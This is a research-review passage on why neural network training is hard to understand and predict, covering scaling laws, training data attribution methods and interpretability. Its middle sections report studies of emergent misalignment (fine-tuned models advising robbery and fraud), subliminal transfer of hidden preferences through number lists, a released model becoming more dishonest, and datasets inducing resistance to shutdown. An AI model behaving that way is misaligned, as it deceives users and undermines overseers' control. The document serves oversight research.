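*Sensitivity to starting conditions* means that a small change at the beginning can lead to very different behaviour later. In networks, they think the scheme for drawing the starting weights matters more than the precise values. Some schemes leave many neurons "saturated", so their output hardly responds to their input and their weights hardly change. In one experiment they cite, the choice of scheme changed the error on test data by up to 12 percentage points. The exact values can matter too, as Kwok and colleagues showed by altering a single weight.

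In training, *feedback* means that the weights affect each other's updates. Feedback is also common in nature. For example, each successful hunt leaves fewer prey, which makes the next hunt harder.

*Context sensitivity* is dependence on the surroundings, which for a network are its training data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang in which an invisible change to one training image flipped the model's answers on 16 of 30 test images.

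| Property | What it hinders in natural science | What it hinders in machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to starting conditions | Confirming that a model of the system is right | Foreseeing the effect of a scheme for starting weights |
| Feedback | Finding a usable formula, so scientists rely on simulations they cannot follow | Finding a usable theory of how the weights move, so researchers rely on experiments and statistics |
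| Context sensitivity | Giving explanations that cover many cases | Foreseeing the effect of the data, and perhaps giving general explanations |

Two entries in the last column are about what Stein and Raidl call *pragmatic understanding*, a notion they take from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. People have it if they can tell roughly what a set-up will lead to without calculating it exactly, and can steer the process towards a result they want. Since all three properties are fundamental to how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable algorithms from the start, might be a "pipe dream".

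### Whether unpredictable means unintelligible

The argument moves from "researchers find it hard to anticipate what training will do" to "researchers may never understand it", and this step is weak. One of Stein and Raidl's own examples shows why. The logistic map, which biologists use to model the size of a population, repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.51, it reaches about 0.530 after ten steps. Starting from 0.52, it reaches about 0.996. Hardly anyone would guess this. But write x as sin²θ for some angle θ, and one step gives

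4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) = (2 sin θ cos θ)² = sin²(2θ)

so each step simply doubles the angle. After ten steps, the difference between two starting angles has grown 1,024 times. This explains both the sensitivity and the two results. Most systems of this kind have no such neat solution, and large networks may not have one either, but sensitivity alone doesn't rule out understanding.

The argument about natural systems also relies on an uncertainty that is absent in training. A meteorologist can't measure the air precisely enough to tell whether a failed forecast is due to the model or the measurements. Stein and Raidl accept that machine learning researchers don't have this problem, because they have the true rule and the true starting point. If a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof rolls off to the left, a record showing that it started slightly left of center explains why.

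Much of their evidence comes from cases that somebody came to understand. The account of saturated neurons explains why certain starting weights slow training down. Koh and Liang calculated which change to their image would have the effect, so it was possible to anticipate the effect, though not by looking at the image. Some of the difficulties that Stein and Raidl attribute to feedback, such as experiments biased towards the result researchers want and concepts that nobody has defined well, are bad habits of a field and could improve.

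Researchers still have no usable theory of how individual weights move in a realistic network, and they may never have one. The claim that some opacity may be irreducible is fair, but the "pipe dream" conclusion is stronger than the argument supports, because people can come to understand a property of training without removing it. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser level of description, as ecologists do when they track the numbers of predators and prey instead of each hunt.

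### Regularities in whole families of networks

There is good evidence that training is regular at such a level. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict the next piece of a small image or the next move in a game of chess. They trained each size for the length of time that made the best use of computing power. They then subtracted from each loss curve an estimate of the loss that no amount of training would remove, and divided the rest by its value at the end of the run. When plotted against the fraction of training completed, the curves for all sizes matched almost exactly.

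When the learning rate fell to zero towards the end of training, the rescaled curves for models of different sizes were closer together, for up to half of the run, than the ordinary curves for models of one size trained with different seeds. This is partly because each curve was divided by its own end point, which cancels some of the random variation in that run.

A short calculation explains the basic pattern. Suppose the average loss of a network with p parameters after t units of training is

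L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where L₀ is the part that never goes away. For a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to p × t, the best balance between size and training time satisfies μ·t^(−μ) = ν·p^(−ν). Write r for ν/μ and x for the fraction of training completed. The rescaled loss is then

(r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

and p has dropped out. If μ and ν are both 0.5, for instance, every network has 1.5 times its final removable loss when it is a quarter of the way through, whatever its size. This formula fits runs with a constant learning rate. For other schedules, Qiu and colleagues needed an additional model of the random noise in training.

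Scaling the learning rate badly as the networks grew made their loss curves stop matching, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly the same. An auditor with the loss curves of a whole family of models could therefore spot such a mistake. All of these networks had the feedback and the sensitivity that Stein and Raidl describe, yet a simple law still held for the average loss.

Physicists have tried to derive such laws from the structure of networks. The blog post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin that describes a network the way physicists describe a gas, using a few large-scale quantities instead of tracking every atom. The book starts with infinitely wide layers, where the mathematics is easier, then corrects for finite width. It describes the average behaviour of all the networks that different random starting weights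 could produce. Its results include how to set the learning rate for each layer and a prediction that a network about as deep as it is wide will behave chaotically.

A reader of the post objected that this was the wrong kind of understanding. If a language model says that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, the theory can't show whether the model has learned the fact wrong or is deliberately answering incorrectly. The author replied that the reader might be right. The loss curves have the same limitation. Both describe training in general, but an overseer usually wants to know how a particular dataset has affected a particular model.

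### Data that gave no warning

Some of the strongest evidence for Stein and Raidl's view comes from experiments in which researchers knew all the data and the result still surprised them.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*. They told a teacher language model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a second copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student now tended to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

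Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per animal and found that the effect is real but fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computing by freezing its weights and training a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. For a 1,000-by-1,000 table, which holds a million weights, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 numbers. With wolves as the teacher's favourite, the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

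It also depended on the standing instruction at the start of each conversation. The 50.4% figure was for students that had the same instruction, which introduces the model as Qwen, in both training and the test. With no instruction in the test, the figure was 12.9%. Someone who had read every list and knew about the teacher could not have predicted whether the student would favour wolves without also knowing the rank and the instruction.

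Earlier training can matter in the same way. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned models to show one behaviour, such as naming the owl as their favourite animal, and checked whether a second, unrelated behaviour also increased. The second behaviour increased only in models that had gone through a certain earlier stage of training. After that stage alone, both behaviours were at or near zero, so tests at that point would have found nothing. A company that fine-tunes a model it bought may therefore have a complete record of its own training and still miss the cause of a new behaviour.

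The other well-known case is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the request presented the insecure code as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

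Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with "Rob a bank", followed by a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers to the same questions had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, which makes dangerous data harder to find by reading it. The effect also appeared when the researchers only rewarded a model for its own bad answers, so it does not depend on copying flawed text.

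The size of the effect is hard to determine. For an openly released model with 7 billion parameters, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that more than 95% of answers were aligned before training on wrong advice and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that such rates depend on the model that judges the answers, the threshold it uses and the questions. Small properties of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers.

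This has happened in a product as well as in experiments. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on data about business skills and learned after release that this had made the model more dishonest. The company left that part of the training out of the next version.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts can predict such effects. Machine learning researchers were shown small datasets that looked ordinary and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. One dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress produced a model that apologised repeatedly when criticised. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. The result shows that experts can see the complete data and still do little better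 than chance. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary data has surprising effects, because Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets whose effects are hard to predict.

### Explanations that came later

These surprises can still be explained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation of how the numbers carry the trait. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires the same shift. Each list carries only a faint trace, which is consistent with the report in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) that most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples. Nief and colleagues also located the effect in their Qwen models. They recovered most of it by switching on the LoRA addition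 only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its instructions.

Researchers still disagree about how to explain emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad data, and found a feature they interpret as a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. They propose that narrow training activates a persona the model had learned in pretraining.

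Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think the effect depends much more on the particular data. They tested a related claim, that models trained on different bad datasets all move in the same direction. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the same content cut misalignment by about half on average.

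They propose instead that the damage spreads to whatever the model already treats as similar to its training questions. Before training the model, they measured how close its internal activity on each of 822 user questions was to its average activity on the training questions. After training, the closer questions tended to get more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it is for groups of up to 20 questions and uses the network layer that gave the best result. The distances also predict only which questions will get the worst answers once training has gone wrong, which is easier than predicting whether training will go wrong.

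### Forecasting what a dataset will do

An overseer who has to approve a training run needs that harder prediction. If people could make it reliably, Stein and Raidl's point about pragmatic understanding would be much weaker, at least for the effects of data.

Sometimes a simple hypothesis about the training data is enough to explain some of a model's behavior. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the idea that language models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems behaving badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data of its 6.9-billion-parameter models cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced the difference but did not remove it.

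Other methods examine the model's internal activity. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits such as evil. To find the direction for evil, they instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and take the difference in its activity. Researchers can then check before training whether the text in a dataset shifts the model's activity in that direction.

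In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make their forecast without a predefined trait. They run the untrained model on the dataset, average its internal activity and add a multiple of this average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. Its answers are the forecast. They tested this on data with hidden preferences, similar to the lists of numbers. The figures are the percentage of answers that named the target.

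| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but would have led an overseer to expect a mild preference instead of an obsession. The last is completely wrong. Ordinary data without a hidden preference also lowered the New York figure, to 0.8%, so the method missed a general effect of fine-tuning. The researchers also chose the best result from a range of multiples, whereas someone making a real forecast would have to choose the multiple in advance.

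The largest test so far, by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Alignment Forecasting*, has more than 5,000 questions of the form "would training this model on this dataset noticeably increase this fault?", where the fault might be flattery or deception. A forecaster's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effects of their own training did no better than guessing.

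Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster from four signals. The first two are an AI system's ratings of how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards the fault in question and how strongly it pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind. The other two are how often the fault appears after training in general and how prone the model already is to it. A simple statistical formula, fitted to the results of weaker models, combines the four signals. It scored 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets. Nearly all of the formula's weight is on the second signal, the general push towards bad behaviour. This fits the idea that such training changes a model's character as a whole, although the forecast could succeed even if that explanation were wrong.

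A score of 0.80 is much better than guessing, but it would not justify approving a training run on the forecast alone. When the test set had equal numbers of both outcomes, the forecaster was right about 70% of the time. The datasets had only 1,000 examples each, and the tests for faults were multiple-choice. Using the signals to remove suspect examples from real training data usually improved the multiple-choice results but had no clear benefit in open conversation.

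AI systems may be better at this than people. On the datasets that Ye and colleagues showed to researchers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, while the researchers were right 63% of the time. That test was easier than the one by Chen and colleagues, because every dataset had an effect and the answer was on a list of eight. Also, two thirds of the datasets caused resistance to being shut down, and many of the model's correct answers came from naming that effect.

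Nearly all of these forecasts require someone to choose a behaviour to check for. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, training a model on outdated bird names made it answer as if it were living in the 19th century, and an overseer would probably not think to check for that. Chen and colleagues suggest using their general signal to forecast whether a dataset will cause any kind of misalignment, but they have not yet tested it on faults that the forecaster never saw.

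## Tracing an output back to training examples

Once a model has given a strange answer, an investigator knows which behaviour to explain and can look for the training examples that caused it. In *training data attribution*, the investigator asks how the model would have answered if a certain example had been missing from its training data or had been given less weight.

The two perceptrons trained on A and B show that the training example responsible for an output can depend on the order of the data. The perceptron that saw A first labels the new point (1, −1) as "+". Without A, its weights would have come from B, and the label would have been "−". Without B, nothing would have changed, because the algorithm never used B. For the perceptron that saw B first, removing B flips the label, and removing A changes nothing.

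### Retraining without the example

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect on an output is to retrain the model without that example. The resulting change is the example's *leave-one-out influence*. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard (2021) illustrate this with four chairs in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*. Three of the chairs weigh 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. The fourth weighs 3 kg and is 60 cm tall. The straight line that best fits all four predicts a height of about 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. Without the small chair, the prediction is 100 cm, so the small chair's influence is about 5 cm. For neural networks, researchers usually measure the change in the loss on a test example, and they keep the settings and starting weights the same in both runs.

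Retraining the model without each example in turn would take a million extra training runs for a dataset of a million examples. It can also miss data that matters. For example, if two scans are nearly identical, removing either one may have no effect, while removing both may change the diagnosis. In principle, the *Shapley value* solves this by averaging an example's effect over all possible subsets of the data. But *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open library of attribution tools, points out that the number of training runs doubles with every added example. A dataset of only 100 examples would need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ runs.

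### Estimating the effect from the finished model

Statisticians developed a shortcut, the *influence function*, in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how the loss on a test example z′ would change if the training example z were missing:

influence of z on z′ = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. Training on z pushed the weights against this gradient, so without z they would move along it. H is the Hessian of the total training loss, which measures its curvature, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far the weights would move. They would move only a little in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data holds them in place, and much further where it is nearly flat. Multiplying by ∇L(z′) then gives how this movement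 would change the loss on the test example.

The one-weight model that predicts w·x provides a check on the formula. With both training examples, its best weight is 1.4, so it predicts 14 for an input of 10. To estimate the effect of removing the example with x = 1 and correct answer 1, the formula divides that example's gradient at w = 1.4, which is 0.8, by the curvature of the total loss, which is 10. This raises the weight by 0.08 and the prediction to 14.8. Retraining without the example gives a weight of 1.5 and a prediction of 15. The estimate is slightly too low because H still includes the curvature of the removed example.

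For a neural network, H is enormous. The small language model with about 133 million weights would need a table of some 18 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate H. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approximations. The crudest leaves H out, so the score measures only how similar the two gradients are. The paper also notes that the formula assumes training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. If the loss is flat in some direction, H has no inverse, and the usual remedy is to add a small constant called damping. K and Søgaard found that small changes in this constant greatly altered the scores.

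### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) uses the record of the training run as well as the finished model. It gives every training example an importance weight, which is 1 in the actual run and would be 0 if the example were left out. The model's output depends on these weights, and calculus can determine how fast it changes with each one.

In the one-weight model, training starts at w = 0.5. The example with x = 2 and correct answer 3 comes first and has importance a. The example with x = 1 and correct answer 1 follows and has importance b. After one pass, the weight is

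w = (0.5 + 0.8a) + 0.2b·(1 − (0.5 + 0.8a))

With a = b = 1, this is 1.24, as before. The slope with respect to a is 0.64, so removing the first example should lower the weight to 0.60. The slope with respect to b is −0.06, so removing the second should raise it to 1.30. Retraining gives exactly these numbers. In a real network, the output does not change linearly as an example's importance falls from 1 to 0, so the slope only approximates the effect of removing the example.

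For a network, the algorithm works backwards from the end of training. It first calculates how sensitive the output is to the final weights. It then loads the saved weights and the batch from the last step, calculates how much each example in that batch affected the output through that step, and carries the sensitivity back to the step before. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the run, then adds up each example's contributions.

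This procedure accounts for the influences between weights that made Søgaard's estimate of a training history so large, without listing them. It takes about three to five times as much compute as the training run. Each backward pass covers all the training examples but only one output, so attributing a thousand answers takes a thousand passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining several outputs in each one and estimating the separate results.

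The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance makes only a small change in the slope. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training procedures are not smooth and that finding a smooth variant can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those first steps, and Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes in this part of training make runs diverge the most.

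### Checking estimates against retraining

The standard test of these methods is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this with many different parts missing. They then rank the retrained models by their actual losses and by the losses the attribution method predicted, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

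Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2, an older language model, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and retrained 400 times.

| Method | What it uses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole recorded run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

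Ilyas and Engstrom had similar results with Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. When they removed a random 1% of its fine-tuning data, their method scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. Its predictions became less accurate when they removed as much as 20%. Because the score is based on random groups of examples, a method could score well and still misjudge the few examples an investigator cares about.

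Another kind of test checks whether a method finds the documents that contain a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. One well-known method, TRAK, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but less than 10% when it appeared in fifty. A simple search for matching words did much better than most of the gradient methods.

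Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the loss. The usual gradient for a word includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. A model that has learned a fact well is nearly certain of the crucial word, so that word contributes very little to the gradient compared with the rest of the document. Removing this factor and scoring only the most important words of each document raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

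However, a document can state a fact and still have no leave-one-out influence. If fifty documents state the fact, a model trained without one of them would probably still learn it from the other forty-nine. A document can also have influence without stating the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or state a certain fact, to confirm that the models learned it from those sentences. The examples that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. An investigator who looks only for documents that resemble the output may therefore miss some of its causes.

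### The objection that attributions change from run to run

Søgaard considers training data attributions generally unreliable and hard to evaluate, largely because of his experiments with K. They trained small networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and As from Bs. They changed either the starting weights, the order of the data or the batch size, and checked whether the same training images remained influential. For the digits, the rank correlation between two data orders was only 0.05 for leave-one-out influence and 0.07 for influence functions.

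Their explanation is that an example's effect depends on the state of the model when the example arrives. In the one-weight model, the example with x = 1 and correct answer 1 raises the final weight by 0.02 if it comes first, but lowers it by 0.06 if it comes second, because the weight has already risen above 1 by then. The example therefore has no influence independent of the training order for a method to discover.

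K and Søgaard conclude that an attribution from one training run does not reliably predict what will happen in another, and that leave-one-out influence is too unstable to be the standard for judging faster methods. They propose averaging an example's influence over many model states, and judging methods by whether they can find training examples that an attacker has tampered with.

The claim that all the methods are extremely sensitive is too strong. TraceIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints, had a rank correlation of 0.95 between data orders for the digits. This stability doesn't show that TraceIn is accurate, since a method that gave every model the same scores would be perfectly stable but useless. The task was also very easy, with the networks right at least 95% of the time, so removing one image out of 1,000 probably had little effect to measure.

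### One run or all possible runs

Ilyas and Engstrom respond by asking how a particular model would have turned out without an example if the starting weights, the order of the data and everything else about the training run had stayed the same. A can then be responsible in one perceptron and B in the other without contradiction, since each answer is correct for its own model. With all randomness fixed, retraining has only one possible result, which provides an exact standard for judging the estimates.

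In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead consider how removing an example would change the distribution of models that training might produce. If both orders are equally likely, half of the perceptrons label (1, −1) as "+". Without A, none of them would, and without B, all of them would. This result doesn't depend on which order was used to train a particular perceptron.

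Averaging predictions across training runs can hide part of the effect of removing a training example. In one experiment, a network learned a curve from a handful of points. Removing one point hardly changed the average prediction at one input, but it made the predictions there vary much more from run to run. A hospital that wants its model to give the same diagnosis after retraining would want to know which examples have this effect.

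Mlodozeniec and colleagues also think that leave-one-out influence is "not broken, just noisy". Suppose leaving out an example changes a language model's loss by 0.0001. Reshuffling alone produced a standard deviation of 0.0072 in the 300-million-parameter model, so researchers would need about 41,000 runs with the example and as many without it to distinguish its effect from chance. A low correlation between two single runs is therefore no evidence that the average effect is unstable. This argument defends leave-one-out influence as a concept, but measuring that influence still takes just as many training runs.

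Influence functions fit the question about all possible runs better than their original derivation suggests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the result of differentiating through a training run approaches the influence function, apart from a component in flat directions, if the run settles into a minimum with steadily shrinking steps. This holds even if the loss has many minima. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods reached about 90% late in training. Large models usually stop training well before they settle in this way, which may be one reason influence functions do much worse on them.

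Which question to ask depends on the overseer's task. Someone investigating why a released model gave a dangerous answer needs to know about that model's own training run, while someone deciding whether to drop a dataset before the next run needs to know about runs in general, because the next run will use the examples in a new order. What would have happened if the company had removed a document before training is also a question about runs in general. The fixed-run method leaves a gap in the document's batch and keeps all the other examples in place, but the computer would probably have shuffled the remaining documents differently.

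### Long training runs

Most good results for fixed runs come from fine-tuning, which is short. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on language models they trained from scratch, half on web text and half on arithmetic. The models had to solve problems such as "take 7, add 45, then multiply by 3", but the two-step problems they had seen in training all put the multiplication first.

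For a complete run of 30,518 steps with an 86-million-parameter model, almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. The sensitivity that the algorithm carries backwards grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the whole run, which is too large for a computer's usual number format. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with retraining was only about 0.2, not clearly better than chance. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the length of the run and the learning rate as the main sources of one kind of error in related methods.

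This supports Stein and Raidl's view that sensitivity makes training hard to understand. The complete record was available and the calculus was correct, but the slope was accurate only for changes far smaller than removing actual data.

The method worked over short stretches, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 when Lee and colleagues attributed 100 steps at a time in a 152-million-parameter model. But when they changed the seed, batch size or update rule, the rankings of individual blocks of text were almost unrelated (correlations of −0.01 to 0.09). So K and Søgaard's finding about small image classifiers also holds for a modern attribution method applied to language models.

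The *kinds* of text that mattered were much more consistent. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful, as in the data as a whole. Lee and colleagues measured the overall benefit of each kind by removing it and continuing training, with three seeds each.

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
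| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Traces of computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The zero result is less striking than it looks because the test problems had the same format as the worked examples. Without those examples, the model may have learned neither the format nor the arithmetic.

### Influence as movement towards the final weights

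*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* covers whole runs of much larger models by asking an easier question. It defines an example's contribution as the amount by which its update brings the weights closer to where they ended up:

contribution = (distance to final weights before)² − (distance after)²

In the one-weight model, the weight went from 0.5 to 1.3 and then to 1.24. The first example contributes 0.544 and the second 0.0036. The second example moved the weight away from its best value of 1.4, but it still counts as progress because the run happened to end at 1.24.

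The researchers applied this measure to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using 154 saved checkpoints from each run. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution was highest after about 40,000 of the 143,000 steps. Almost no examples moved the weights away from their final values in the first half of training, but about 8–10% did near the end. Literature was more prominent among the strongest contributors early on, and text about science and computers became more prominent later. Difficult text contributed most in the middle of training.

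These broad patterns hardly depended on the seed, except in one run where training went wrong. Model size mattered more. In the two smallest models, scientific and technical text became *more* common among the weakest contributors towards the end, and the pattern for the strongest contributors varied across the six sizes.

The measure does not estimate what would have happened without an example, and the researchers do not present it as causal. It also depends heavily on the end point. When they used the weights at step 30,000 as the end point, the new ranking of examples had a correlation of −0.55 with the original ranking. The study is good evidence that some general facts about a run do not depend on its random choices, but it can't show that a particular text made a model behave in a particular way.

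### How much training opacity attribution removes

Researchers have used influence functions on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but did not retrain them to check the results. The largest model with a published check seems to be the 7-billion-parameter model that Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned on text about hazardous biology and other subjects. They used MAGIC to find the words that most improved its score on a biosecurity test, then retrained it without the top 10%. The table compares this check with others of the same method.

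| Parameters | Part of training | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | Complete run from scratch | Score of 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |
| 152 million | 100 steps at a time | Score of 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| 2 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Score of 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| 7 billion | Fine-tuning with LoRA | Test loss rose by 0.062, against 0.003 for random removal | Quirke and colleagues |

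The check on the largest model is the weakest. It shows that the method picked out words that mattered, but not that the method could predict the effect of removing any other part of the data.

For a short fine-tuning run with a complete log, attribution can remove much of the training opacity. The algorithm can calculate the slope for a single parameter as easily as for an answer, so an expert could say roughly how much each example contributed to either, but might still not understand why. In the experiment with wolves and lists of numbers, attribution might identify the lists that did most to create the preference, but a reader would still see only numbers in them.

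An investigator may be able to fix a problem without knowing why the training data caused it. Quirke and colleagues describe a study that used their software to find the training data responsible for emergent misalignment. Removing this data reduced the misalignment about as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text, and sometimes more.

Nobody has shown that attribution can reliably trace a large model's answer to individual pretraining documents. Developers can still train smaller models without a whole category of text to study its effect, although the results may not carry over to the large model. The makers of open models such as Llama and Qwen generally release only the finished weights, so outside auditors can differentiate only through fine-tuning they have run themselves.

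## The limits of inspecting large models

An outside auditor who has only a model's finished weights cannot trace an answer back through pretraining, but can still look inside the model for what produced it. Søgaard compares this work to summarising a long book. A one-page summary of *The Lord of the Rings* leaves out most of the story, and a half-page summary leaves out more. Likewise, an explanation short enough to understand can't include everything the network computes. Søgaard calls this a trade-off between abstractiveness (how far an explanation condenses the original) and faithfulness (how well it matches the original).

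### Choosing how much to leave out

Søgaard proposes looking for the explanation that minimises a weighted sum:

mismatch with the model + λ · size of the explanation

The number λ sets how much weight size gets. Suppose a bank uses a large network to decide on loans, and an analyst has written three sets of rules that imitate it. Each set's mismatch is the percentage of applications on which it and the network disagree.

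| Explanation | Mismatch | Total with λ = 1 | Total with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rule | 12 | 13 | 12.1 |
| 3 rules | 6 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 40 rules | 1 | 41 | 5 |

The three rules are best if λ is 1, and the forty rules are best if it is 0.1. The formula does not determine which value is right. A customer who wants to know roughly what the bank looks for might prefer the three rules, while an evaluator would worry about the 6% of applications those rules misclassify.

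Søgaard hopes that learning theory can provide guarantees for such explanations. For example, the analyst could estimate how often the forty rules disagree with the network by comparing the two on a large random sample of applications. The estimate would hold only for applications like those sampled, and all the disagreements could involve one unusual group of customers. The one-sentence explanation of Jane Street's puzzle network failed in this way on long texts.

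The proposal also doesn't specify whether the explanation must match the network's computation or only its outputs. A set of rules can reproduce every output of a network by a different method. The ten Pythia runs that continued a sentence with "Anna" used between one and five attention heads, yet a summary of their answers would fit all ten about equally well. An overseer who wants to know how a model works needs an explanation that matches its computation as well as its answers.

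Making the network smaller does not avoid the trade-off. Researchers can sometimes remove 95% of a network's weights with only a small loss of performance. For the small language model with 133,830,912 weights, this would leave about 6.7 million, which would take 77 days to read aloud at one per second. Even if the same cut somehow worked four times in a row, 836 weights would remain, nearly twice as many as in the AlgZoo network that specialists could not fully explain. A model with a trillion weights would still have 50 billion after one cut.

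Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that mattered most to the model's output. They are easy to read because they give only one number per pixel or word, but Søgaard cites research that found the existing methods unreliable.

### Neurons and features

During a forward pass, a network's neurons and layers produce lists of numbers called activations. The most direct way to explain these would be to find out what each neuron responds to. For years this looked hopeless, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

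Many researchers therefore turned to *features*, which are directions in the activations that a second network learns to pick out. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites an activation h as a weighted sum of a few of them. In a typical version, training minimises

‖h − (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

This has the same form as Søgaard's proposal. The squared term measures the mismatch, and the other term keeps the sum short. Researchers then label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

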